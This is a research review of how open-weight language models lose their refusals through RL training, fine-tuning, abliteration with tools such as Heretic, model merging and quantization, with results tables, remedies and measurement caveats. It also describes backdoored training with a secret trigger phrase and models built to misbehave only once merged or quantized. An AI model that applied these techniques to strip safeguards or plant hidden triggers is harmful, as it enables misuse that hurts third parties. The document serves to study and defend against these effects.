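*GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) tested reinforcement learning, instead of training on example answers, on 15 models with 7 to 20 billion weights, including several reasoning models. Each model wrote several answers to a harmful prompt, a second language model scored them, and training reinforced the ones that complied most fully. A single, fairly mild prompt was enough for this training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model, complied with 13 percent of requests before training and 93 percent afterwards on a benchmark covering 44 kinds of harm. On StrongREJECT, which also measures how specific and convincing an answer is, its score rose from 0 to only 46 percent.

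Reinforcement learning with one prompt uses less data than fine-tuning on ten examples, but it takes more computation because it has to generate and score answers many times instead of training on answers already written.

Volkov estimated that removing refusals from models of equal ability took hundreds of GPU hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. He extrapolated the first figure from a project that taught a small model to follow general instructions. Some of the fall reflects smaller models becoming more capable, since an 8-billion-weight model of 2024 matched a 65-billion-weight one from the start of the period. The drop in the table from $200 to $2.50 for a 70-billion-weight model also exaggerates the fall in cost, because Lermen and colleagues included the cost of producing their training data, while Volkov reused existing data and counted only GPU time.

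Removing refusals from the largest open-weight models costs more, but an individual can still afford it. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion weights. With less than $500 of computation and about ten hours of work, a tester cut the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100 to 5 percent while preserving nearly all its abilities. That limit is two and a half times the 2023 budget for Llama 2 70B, but Kimi K2.5 has about fourteen times as many weights.

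The low price also matters for regulation. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that under European Union guidelines a person who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification is significant. Removing refusals uses far too little computation to count as significant.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals too

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned their two models on harmless data. One dataset was Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. One pass through it raised the share of answers with the worst harmfulness score from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2 7B. Dolly, a similar collection, raised it to 23.9 and 12.1 percent, respectively. These increases are much smaller than those from deliberate removal, but the people who cause them may not know they have done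 so. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the categories that lost the most protection.

The team suggested two explanations. The model might forget its safety training as it learns something new, which often happens to neural networks. Or training a model to be helpful might directly conflict with training it to refuse.

Their 2023 experiments could not separate the two. Cao and colleagues have since found that their fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, which is strong evidence against simple forgetting. The change was at the last token before the reply, from which the model predicts its first word. A classifier fitted to each original model's activations showed that harmful requests had drifted towards the harmless side. Models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 38 percent of the original separation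 between harmful and harmless requests at that token, compared with 87 percent for the others. The drift was already large after 25 of 200 training steps.

This fits the finding that safety training works largely through the first few words of a reply. Answers in a dataset like Alpaca get straight to the task, so a model trained on them may become more likely to open that way, whatever the request. Cao and colleagues don't claim to have shown this, and their measurements can't establish whether the drift causes the extra compliance or only accompanies it.

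The effect on refusals depended heavily on the kind of training data. All 21 LoRA models trained on Alpaca became at least ten points more compliant with harmful requests, as did 18 of 21 trained on Dolly and 15 of 21 trained on programming instructions. Training on grade-school mathematics or medical exam questions mostly had little effect on refusals. The exception was OLMo 2 13B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on the mathematics problems.

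This does not show that medical fine-tuning is safe. Exam questions have short, fixed answers, but a company building a medical or legal assistant might well train it on conversations, which are closer in form to Alpaca. Cao and colleagues tested no such conversations and no legal data. They also found that in 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, the random seed determined whether the model passed the ten-point mark. A developer who tests one run of a recipe therefore can't assume that another run will give the same result.

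Studies disagree about whether LoRA weakens refusals less than full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Cao and colleagues found that it did in Llama 3.1 8B, which complied with 34 to 59 percent of harmful requests after LoRA on the instruction sets and 54 to 84 percent after full fine-tuning. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found the reverse in LLaVA, a family of models that take images as well as text, but the LLaVA training data contained some harmful examples. After the researchers removed them, the two methods had about the same effect. LoRA may learn faster from a few harmful examples, while full fine-tuning on clean data changes the model more overall.

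### Getting refusals back

Removing harmful examples from the training data, as the LLaVA researchers did, restored only part of the lost safety. A more direct remedy is to add examples of refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, adding 100 refusals lowered the harmfulness rate from 91.8 to 23.0 percent. The gain was smaller with the Alpaca dataset, where adding 500 refusals lowered the rate from 31.8 to 19.7 percent and adding 1,000 did not lower it further. None of these mixtures brought the rate back to its level before fine-tuning.

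Other methods correct the weights after fine-tuning. *Safe LoRA* (2024) adjusts the LoRA matrices to realign them with the change made by safety training. After training on purely harmful data, a model scored 4.66 on a five-point harmfulness scale, and the correction returned it to roughly its original score. The correction also had little effect on usefulness. On a dialogue-summarising task, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama 2's score from 34 to around 50 percent, and the corrected model reached 49. These results are better than those from mixing refusals into the training data, though the method's developers ran the tests themselves, on two small Llama models.

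Testing a model after fine-tuning can also miss harmful behavior. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary refusals and on harmful examples that all contained a secret phrase. On their standard test the model looked nearly as safe as the original, with a harmfulness rate of 4.2 percent, but the rate was 63.3 percent when they added the phrase to the same requests. Screening the training data can fail too. Ten examples that contained nothing harmful, and only taught the model to put obedience first, passed every filter the team tried and raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0 to 87.3 percent.

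All these remedies work only if whoever controls the training cooperates. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can add refusals to every job or correct the weights before handing over access, and someone who weakens a model by accident may be glad to do the same. A person who downloaded the weights to remove the refusals will skip the repair. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* that no mitigation then available was guaranteed to prevent the loss of safeguards in either open or hosted models. Gomes cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were still enough to undo safeguards.

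## Experiments that remove refusals by editing weights

Abliteration removes refusals without fine-tuning, usually by editing the refusal direction out of the weights. This eliminates nearly every refusal in some controlled tests, but in others a similar edit hardly affects the model. Researchers disagree about whether newer models resist abliteration better.

### Near-complete removal in five models

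*One Pass to Break Them All* (Orr, 2026) reports a test of five safety-trained models from Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral AI and NVIDIA, with 8 to 30 billion weights each, before and after they were abliterated with the open-source tool Heretic. Each version got the same 110 requests about weapons, malware, phishing, violent extremism and child exploitation. A judge model classified the answers, and a manual audit followed. Alice, the company that ran the test, sells AI safety services and so has a commercial interest in showing that built-in safeguards fail.

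The original models complied with 32 of 550 requests (5.8 percent), and the edited versions complied with 539 (98.0 percent). Every edited model complied with at least 96 percent. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, a mixture-of-experts model, refused every request before the edit and complied with every one afterwards. Editing all the models took less than an hour on one consumer machine.

Orr also tested Dolphin 3.0, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its makers had fine-tuned to remove safety restrictions. It complied with only 57 percent of the requests before Orr abliterated it and 97 percent afterward.

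Orr counted partial answers as refusals, which makes the 98 percent a conservative estimate but also makes the original models look somewhat safer than they were. None of the requests disguised the harm. Orr used only one tool and did not check whether the answers would work.

### One edit, very different results

*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) tested many more models with a less adaptable method. It applied the same direction-based edit to 24 models with between 0.6 billion and about a trillion weights. The researchers work at Cracken AI, a company that builds AI agents for authorised hacking, and wanted to remove only refusals about cybersecurity.

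Model size was a poor predictor of how far refusals fell. They fell by 38.9 percentage points in Qwen3 8B but by only 1.4 in Qwen3 14B, a larger model from the same series. They fell by 22.8 points in the trillion-weight Kimi K2 and not at all in Mistral Large, which has 123 billion weights. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that the type of safety training was the best predictor, with models trained by DPO losing the most refusals. But they list the same type for both Qwen3 models, and nearly every type in their sample was used by only one developer, so the effect of training type is hard to separate from that of the developer's other practices.

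A different edit may still work on a model when this one fails. The team reports that other tools can abliterate Mistral Large, though they remove its refusals on all subjects.

Results for Qwen3 depend heavily on the procedure. In Orr's test, the 8-billion-weight version refused 95.5 percent of requests before the edit and complied with 99.1 percent after it. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, removed a direction from a Qwen3 model's activations while it ran and found no drop in refusals. The three teams estimated the direction differently and used different test requests, so "resistant" in any one of these studies describes how a model responded to one particular edit.

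### Older and newer releases compared

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, reports that standard abliteration usually works on older models but is "woefully inadequate" for the latest ones. His alternative, arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), searches for weight changes that make the model process harmful requests much as it processes harmless ones, while leaving its handling of harmless requests unchanged. It does not look for a refusal direction. Weidmann was recommending his own method, and his evidence was a note, submitted with the code, that compared ARA with direction-based edits on gpt-oss-20b.

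Young tested the claim in November 2026 on five pairs of models, each made up of two releases from the same developer, 9 to 23 months apart. Young edited every model with three or four direction-based methods and with ARA. An automated search tried many versions of each edit. Every model had the same number of trials and the same limit on how far the edit could shift the first word of replies to harmless requests. Young kept the version with the fewest refusals within that limit.

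The final test used 972 harmful requests that were not used in the search. A judge model called WildGuard classified each answer as a refusal or not. The table gives the percentage of requests refused, first by the older model and then by the newer one. The direction-based column shows the average across the methods in Young's results.

| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based edits | After ARA |
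|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → Qwen3.8 27B | 77 → 90 | 31 → 42 | 6 → 40 |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 88 → 89 | 61 → 66 | 27 → 1 |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | 83 → 84 | 21 → 58 | 13 → 11 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → Mistral Small 3.2 | 56 → 74 | 14 → 13 | 5 → 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3.5 4B | 72 → 88 | 25 → 42 | 5 → 19 |

After direction-based edits, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 point below the older model's to 37 points above it. After ARA, the range was from 26 points below to 34 points above. Young had predicted that the newer model would keep more refusals under every method, but this did not hold for any of the four larger pairs.

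The OLMo pair fits Weidmann's claim well. The two original models refused about equally often, but the direction-based edits left far more refusals in the newer one, while ARA did not. The Gemma pair supports the claim more weakly. The larger Qwen pair showed the opposite pattern, with ARA losing more of its effect on the newer model than the direction-based edits did. In the Mistral pair, neither kind of edit worked noticeably worse on the newer model.

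### Why the answer changes

How resistant a model appears depends heavily on the editing method. Gemma 4 still refused 90.1 percent of requests after the standard direction-based edit, but only 0.6 percent after ARA. Testing only the first edit would have made the model look highly resistant. Results also varied among direction-based methods. In the OLMo pair, the newer model's refusal rate was 14 to 61 percentage points higher than the older model's, depending on the method.

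Some of the original models also refused at different rates before editing. The newer Mistral model refused 18 points more often than its predecessor, but after editing the two refused at almost the same rate, so the edits removed more refusals from the newer one. A model may refuse more after editing because it refused more to begin with. That can't explain the OLMo result, because the two original OLMo models refused at the same rate.

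The choice of test requests could reverse a result. Of the 972 requests, 772 came from public test sets and 200 were requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. After direction-based edits, Gemma 4 refused 49.3 points more of the code requests than Gemma 2 did, but 6.8 points fewer of the public ones. Weighting the two groups by size gives

(200 × 49.3 − 772 × 6.8) / 972 ≈ 4.7

which is the increase of about 5 points in the table. A test with only the public requests would have found the newer Gemma slightly easier to edit.

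Hadetskyi and colleagues saw a similar effect in Kimi K2. Their edit reduced refusals of cybersecurity requests from 100 to 7 percent on a test set they wrote, but only from 88 to 51 percent on one compiled from public benchmarks. They found that the edited model complied most readily with requests resembling those used to calculate the edit.

Architecture explains part of the difference between releases. Both Gemma models and both OLMo models have the normalisation step that restores part of a removed direction. When Young corrected one method for this, refusals fell by 20 points in Gemma 4 and by 4 in Gemma 2, though the correction badly damaged Gemma 4's general abilities. Refusals still differed by 57 points between the two OLMo models under the corrected method.

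Refusal training is another possible cause of the OLMo gap. Young cites work by Labunets on a small OLMo 2 model, in which training with more varied refusal openings could make single-direction edits less effective. Young did not test whether this explains the results for the larger models. The newer releases also differ from the older ones in size, training data and other design choices, so none of the five comparisons isolates the effect of better safety training.

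### How much a single run can show

The search for an edit starts from random choices, so two runs on the same model can produce different edits. Young repeated the search only for the smallest pair of models. With a second random seed, the refusal rate changed in all ten combinations of model and method, by a median of 9.4 percentage points and in one case by 25.2. After ARA, the newer model's refusal rate had been 14 points higher than the older model's with the first seed, but this difference disappeared with the second.

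From these repeats Young estimated that the result of one search has a standard deviation of about 9.2 points. Comparing an older and a newer model involves two searches, each with its own random error, so the standard deviation of the difference is

9.2 × √2 ≈ 13 points

A difference therefore has to exceed about 26 points, or two standard deviations, to stand out from the variation between runs. Only 5 of the 16 differences in the four larger pairs were that large. If results instead vary less when a refusal rate is close to 0 or 100 percent, which is also plausible, only one difference stands out, and it came from a direction-based edit of the OLMo pair. Ten repeats were too few to show which assumption is better, and both counts depend on large models varying about as much as the small ones.

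This matters most for ARA, because Young ran only one ARA search on each of the larger models. The direction-based figures in the table average several methods, which evens out some of the random error. The 34-point rise for Qwen and the 26-point fall for Gemma are the most striking results in the study, and a second run could shrink either considerably.

Across the four larger pairs, the newer models refused 12.8 points more on average after direction-based edits, but the 95 percent confidence interval includes zero, running from 13.9 points fewer to 39.5 points more. There is good evidence that one recent model, Olmo 3.1, resists these edits better than its predecessor, but no good evidence yet of a general trend.

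A model that resists a short search may still have little protection, because a person who wants an unrestricted model can keep searching, accept a larger change to the model's behaviour or switch methods. On one data-centre GPU, a search on one of the larger models took a median of 18 minutes for a direction-based method and 81 minutes for ARA. Young measured how many refusals remained after a fixed amount of effort, and more effort might remove more of them.

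### What counts as a refusal

Heretic's search has to count refusals thousands of times, so it uses a fast test that looks for stock refusal phrases near the start of each answer. This test can miss a refusal such as "This is a matter for the police," which contains no stock phrase. It can also count an answer as a refusal when the model writes, "I cannot stress enough how dangerous this is," and then gives full instructions. Orr often saw edited models put a warning before harmful content.

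A search that minimises the count of refusal phrases may also favour edits that only teach a model to avoid those phrases. Young cites an informal comparison by a Heretic contributor in which counting phrases gave 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests, while using a judge model gave more than 33.

When Young applied phrase counts to the opening of each answer, as Heretic does, the average refusal rate across 42 edited models was within half a point of WildGuard's, although Young had expected phrase counts to be too low in general. For individual models, they were off by an average of 7 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. When Young applied them to whole answers, they counted 8.4 points more refusals than WildGuard, mainly because long answers often contain warnings further on. No standard correction would make a published phrase count reliable.

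Researchers often measure agreement between two sets of labels with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

*p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the two methods agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each method labels an answer a refusal. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. On the edited versions of the larger models, phrase matching and WildGuard agreed on about 72 percent of whole answers, compared with 53 percent expected by chance, so kappa is 0.19 / 0.47, or 0.40.

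The table compares this with other figures. Those from Xie and colleagues come from a 2025 study that Young cites. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a study of refusal mechanisms, checked its judge, Llama Guard 3, against human raters.

| Labels compared | Kappa | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching and WildGuard, original models | 0.73 | Young |
| Phrase matching and WildGuard, edited larger models | 0.40 | Young |
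| WildGuard and a second judge model, original models | 0.90 | Young |
| WildGuard and a second judge model, edited models | 0.82 | Young |
| Phrase matching and people | 0.37 | Xie and colleagues |
| WildGuard and people | 0.61 | Xie and colleagues |
| Judge models fine-tuned for the task and people | about 0.81 | Xie and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 3 and people, on whether an answer helped | 0.90 | *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* |
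| Two people, on whether an answer was a refusal | 0.82 | *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* |

Phrase matching identifies refusals acceptably in unmodified models but poorly in edited ones. Hadetskyi and colleagues used it for all 24 models and acknowledge that it can misclassify borderline answers. Some of the refusals they counted after editing may therefore have been compliant answers with a warning attached.

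Judge models identify refusals more accurately than phrase matching, at least in ordinary answers. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, the judge correctly separated compliance from non-compliance in 95 of 100 answers from models accessed through an API. Edited models produce stranger text, and far fewer people have checked judges on it. Agnihotri and colleagues had two people label answers from ten models and their edited versions, and the two agreed on 195 of 200. Refusal counts from the best judge, ChatGPT-5, correlated with the human counts at about 0.98, compared with 0.75 for phrase matching. But the check covered only ten requests, half of them harmless, and counts can correlate highly even when a judge mislabels individual answers.

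WildGuard also shares a developer, the Allen Institute for AI, with the OLMo models it judged, and the training data for both OLMo releases includes prompts from the dataset used to train WildGuard. With a different judge, the gap between the OLMo models after direction-based edits was 32.3 points instead of 36.9, so the main finding doesn't depend on this connection.

The judges' labels differ even more on how harmful the remaining answers are. Of the larger edited models' answers that WildGuard did not label as refusals, one classifier labeled 75.1 percent harmful, while WildGuard labeled 55.8 percent harmful. Young did not have people check these labels, but recommends that future audits have people label about 100 of the disputed answers for each pair of models.

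## Experiments on merging and quantization

Most people merge or quantize models for reasons unrelated to refusals, but both operations change the weights that produce refusals. Researchers have measured how much safety behaviour each operation can remove by accident, and how much a merged model loses when one of its source models has already had its safety training removed.

### Adding and subtracting what training changed

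Suppose safety training raised one weight from 0.20 to 0.50, and removing that training later returned it to 0.20. Merging the safety-trained model with the stripped one by averaging their weights gives 0.35, so half of the 0.30 change remains.

Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats such changes as quantities to add or subtract. Subtracting an original model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version gives a list of differences called a task vector, τ. A merge then computes

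θ(merged) = θ(original) + λτ

where θ stands for all the weights and λ sets how much of the change to add. In the example, τ is −0.30 for the stripped model, and λ = 0.5 gives the same 0.35 as averaging. Someone who wants several skills adds several task vectors. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* points out that a person can also subtract the task vector of safety training, which may recover a model without it.

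Halving the change in the weights does not necessarily halve the change in behaviour. The start of a reply can be modelled as a choice between refusing and answering, where the probability of refusing is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)) and *d* is the refusal's lead in the model's internal scores. A simplifying assumption is that *d* changes in proportion to the weights. For a blatant request, safety training might have raised *d* from −2 to 6, and the probability of refusing from 12 to 99.8 percent. A merge that undoes half of the change in the weights would then lower *d* to 2 and the probability to 88 percent. For a borderline request, training might have raised *d* from −6 to 2. The same merge would lower *d* to −2 and the probability from 88 to 12 percent.

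### Merges with ordinary and uncensored models

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and colleagues (2024) showed that using standard methods to merge specialist models into a safety-trained model made it less safe. They gave the merged models a fixed set of harmful prompts and used a judge model, Llama Guard, to classify the answers.

*When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested merging more systematically. It merged each of three original models with a version fine-tuned for mathematics and, separately, with a public uncensored version. Four merging methods and five values of λ gave 120 merges. Each merge answered 400 harmful requests, and an answer counted as harmful only if two judge models both called it unsafe. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for plain task arithmetic with the uncensored versions. When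 λ is 100 percent, the merge is identical to the uncensored model.

| Share of the uncensoring change added | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 19.5 | 17.0 | 48.3 |
| 20% | 26.8 | 18.2 | 50.7 |
| 40% | 32.5 | 24.7 | 57.8 |
| 60% | 46.0 | 30.7 | 59.0 |
| 80% | 58.0 | 38.0 | 62.7 |
| 100% | 60.3 | 53.0 | 65.2 |

Adding 80 percent of the change produced 94 percent of the total increase in harmful answers in Qwen but only 58 percent in Llama. Nobody could have predicted either figure from the weights. The merging method mattered much less, as the results from all four methods were within 3.5 percentage points of each other.

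The mathematics merges affected the models differently. Mistral's rate of harmful answers rose to between 50 and 67 percent, about as high as with the uncensored version, while the rates for Qwen and Llama fell below their original levels. Ma and colleagues attribute most of that fall to the way the judges scored requests for copyrighted text, so it is poor evidence that learning mathematics makes a model safer. They suggest that a model with weak safety training loses some of it in any merge, while a better-trained one tolerates a harmless merge. This is still a guess, because the main comparison included only one model with weak safety training.

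Other results support the second half of it. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports near-zero compliance with plain harmful requests across the ten pairwise merges of five task-specific models. "One bad model spoils the bunch" is therefore too strong as a general rule for merges of ordinary specialist models. But plain requests are an easy test. One of the mathematics merges of Qwen gave harmful answers to only about 10 percent of plain requests, but to 70 percent when Ma and colleagues wrapped them in well-known jailbreak framings. The original Qwen's rate under those framings was 76 percent, so the merge had inherited this weakness. By contrast, merging Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, with an uncensored version raised its rate under the same framings from 16 to 72 percent.

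Hobbyists often merge models of mixed and poorly documented origin, and researchers have studied the safety of the results much less than their usefulness. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit et al., 2026) found that task arithmetic was the only method that reliably improved general performance when the merged models were this varied. The closest controlled evidence on safety comes from Ma and colleagues' tests of other public uncensored versions of Qwen2.5 7B. Two of these gave harmful answers to 63 and 68 percent of requests on their own. After a merge with λ = 0.6, the rates fell to 47 and 62 percent, so two similarly compliant models produced rather different merges. The most compliant model in the audit *Uncensored AI in the Wild* was also a merge.

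### Keeping or restoring safety in a merge

Hammoud and colleagues proposed generating synthetic safety data and using it to set the proportions of each merge. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues instead interpolated between the weight changes from specialist training and those from safety training, and reported that the resulting specialist models were safer and still useful. *SafeMERGE* describes a more selective repair that blends in layers from a safety-trained model only where the fine-tuned layers have drifted from safe behaviour.

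Ma and colleagues used a projection much like the one in abliteration to protect refusals. They compared each original model with an abliterated copy to find the directions in which the weights had changed, then removed those directions from a task vector before adding it. On Qwen, this cut harmful answers in the 60 percent merge from 46.0 to 18.2 percent, slightly below the original model's rate, and scores on grade-school mathematics stayed the same.

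That was a favourable test, because the uncensored version in the merge was also the one used to define the directions. For the two other public versions, the correction lowered the rate from 62 to 42 percent for the one made with a different abliteration recipe, and only from 47 to 45 percent for the one uncensored by fine-tuning. Someone who doesn't know how a model in the merge lost its refusals therefore can't rely on this correction.

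Merging can also reduce safety without an uncensored model, as when a chat model is blended back towards its pretrained version. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* argues that such merges create no new risk, since the pretrained model is already public and the merge is at least as safe. Ma and colleagues' uneven results are a reason to test each merge to see whether it is at least as safe. The argument that the pretrained model is already public also overlooks the chat model's skill at following instructions, much of which a blend may keep while refusing less.

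### Rounding the weights

Quantization changes nearly every weight, but the changes are small and don't target refusals. If a group of weights ranges from −0.30 to 0.45, the 16 evenly spaced values available at 4 bits are 0.05 apart, so rounding moves a weight by at most 0.025. At 8 bits there are 256 values, and the largest error is about 0.0015.

Quantization formats choose their rounded values in different ways. GGUF, the file format of the runtime llama.cpp, comes in versions from 2 to 8 bits. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to decide how to round, most often to 4 bits. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared these formats on six models with up to about 7 billion weights. The table shows the largest change in refusal rate that a judge model found for each format.

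| Format | Models tested | Largest change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit (Q8_0) | 4 | 2.6 |
| GGUF, 6-bit (Q6_K) | 6 | 1.8 |
| GGUF, 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | 6 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2-bit (Q2_K) | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 |

At 4 bits, the largest change was under 3 points in one format and over 50 in two others. By Kadadekar's main measure, the refusal rate of the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, fell 62 points after AWQ and 68 after GPTQ. The judge's largest figures are lower, so part of that drop depends on how refusals are counted. In nine of the 45 quantized copies, refusals fell by at least 10 points while a standard measure of answer quality dropped by less than 2 points or improved, so someone who checked only answer quality would have approved all nine.

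Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about AWQ. They tested nine models at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, and collected about 322,000 answers. At 4 bits, seven of the nine were as hard to attack as before, or harder. The clear exception was SmolLM3 3B, the weakest model to begin with, where the attack success rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent. Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, was a bigger problem than quantization. At the highest temperature, up to 53 percent of a vulnerable model's decisions were unstable, even where the average attack success rate changed little.

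### Why the studies disagree

Differences between models are part of the explanation. Bad conversion could be another part, and Kaya discarded a plainly broken GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5 3B. But bad conversion can't explain Kadadekar's nine cases, because the answers kept their quality.

Kaya's experiments suggest a further reason, which is that each quantized copy has its own pattern of rounding errors that affects its behavior. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8 percent of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0 percent for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. By contrast, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B continued into harmful content 24.2 percent of the time when Kaya started its reply with eight tokens of compliance, up from 18.0 percent for the original. Based on human labels, the increase was 19.4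 points instead of 6.2, with a wide margin of error. No 8-bit copy showed a shift that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

Kaya tested whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect by shuffling the rounding errors among neighbouring weights or replacing them with random noise of equal size. Across six such versions of each model, the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every real error appeared to reverse the effect, and doubling the errors roughly doubled it. The direction of each shift therefore came from the particular errors, not from a general response to damage.

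This helps explain how audits could disagree even about the same model and the same nominal method. In Kadadekar's test of plain harmful requests, Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate fell 23 points after AWQ, while Kaya's AWQ copy complied with jailbreak prompts about as often as the original. The two tests used different copies and different prompts, so comparing them doesn't show how much each difference contributed. Kaya also found no shift in either model with the 4-bit GGUF format, which agrees with Kadadekar's table, but results for one version of the format on a few small models are limited evidence that it is safe.

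Quantization to fewer bits does not always reduce refusals. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites work by Hong and colleagues in which moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness compared with coarser compression. Compressing the KV cache, the intermediate results that a model stores during a conversation, instead of the weights has similarly irregular effects. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused 65 percent of harmful requests with either an uncompressed or a 4-bit cache, 77 percent at 3 bits and 35 percent at 2 bits. Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate held steady down to 3 bits, then fell from 72 to 13 percent. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models and found no number of bits that was safe for all of them.

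### Models built to change later

An attacker can exploit both merging and quantization. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues showing that someone can build a model that behaves harmlessly at full precision but misbehaves once a user quantizes it. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) demonstrates a similar attack using models that refuse harmful requests individually but comply once merged. Testing the published file would miss either kind of attack, so a cautious user has to test the version that will run. Neither demonstration shows that anyone has released such a model.

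### How much of the loss could be accidental

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, modified models complied with harmful requests 61 percentage points more often, on average, than unmodified ones. SmolLM3's rise of 17.5 points is less than a third of that, and most of the other models that Prasad and Pal quantized showed no rise. This comparison is rough because the tests used different prompts. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* also found no systematic relationship between a model's compliance and how heavily its maker had quantized it.

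Quantized copies of uncensored models comply with harmful requests mostly because the models were uncensored before they were quantized. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) defines a "compressed redistribution" as an uncensored model repackaged by someone who didn't do the uncensoring, and reports more than two of these for every original uncensored model. Merging can contribute more to compliance. In Qwen, adding 80 percent of the uncensoring change reproduced almost the whole loss of refusals, but only because one of the merged models had already had its refusals removed. A merge with an ordinary mathematics model raised Mistral's harmful answers by about 17 points but didn't raise those of the other two models in the main comparison.

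The large accidental losses occur mostly in small models, in some 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ copies, and in 2-bit copies. They matter most when a copy of a safety-trained model has no "uncensored" label. Someone who downloads a 4-bit Llama 3.2 1B to save memory has no reason to expect that it might refuse 60 points less often than the model Meta released.

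## Measurements of what models can do once they stop refusing

Most of the experiments above measured how often a model refuses, not how well it performs a harmful task. Changing a model's weights can affect its willingness to answer, its general ability and its ability at the harmful task, and these don't always change together.

### Willingness and ability

What matters for misuse is how well a model performs a harmful task after someone removes its refusals, minus how well it performed the task as released. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, call this difference the safety gap. They estimate performance as *c* × *a*, where *c* is the share of dangerous requests the model complies with and *a* is its accuracy on questions that need similar knowledge. If *c*′ and *a*′ are the values after removal, the gap is

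*c*′*a*′ − *ca* = (*c*′ − *c*)*a* + *c*′(*a*′ − *a*)

The first term on the right is ability the model already had but its refusals blocked. The second is ability that the modification added or, if the term is negative, destroyed. When a modification changes only whether the model refuses, the second term is zero and the gap can't be larger than *a*. Removing refusals from a model that can't do a task therefore doesn't improve its performance on that task.

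Suppose an imaginary model, Heron, complies with 5 percent of dangerous requests and has an accuracy of 60 percent. Raising its compliance to 95 percent without changing its accuracy gives a gap of 0.57 − 0.03 = 0.54, where each term is compliance multiplied by accuracy. If the edit also cut its accuracy to 45 percent, the gap would still be about 0.40, so the damaged model would be more useful to an attacker than the original, which almost always refuses.

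### General ability after removal

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tested four abliteration tools on models with 7 to 15 billion weights and compared benchmark scores before and after for three of the models. Scores on grade-school mathematics changed the most, from a gain of 1.51 percentage points to a loss of 18.81, depending on the tool and the model. That loss was 26.5 percent of the original score, which implies a fall from about 71 to 52 percent. The gain is within sampling error, so it is not evidence that abliteration improves mathematics.

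Losses varied greatly by tool. DECCP and ErisForge, which make a single edit without a search, lowered scores by an average of only 0.13 and 0.28 points across the three models. No combination of tool and model gained more than 1.51 points, so neither average could include a loss of 18.81 points. That loss must have come from Heretic or FailSpy's abliterator.

Mathematics is a sensitive test because one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. In Young's 2026 comparison of older and newer models, capping how far an edit could shift the first word of replies did not limit the loss of ability. The first word of a reply is a poor indicator of the reasoning that follows.

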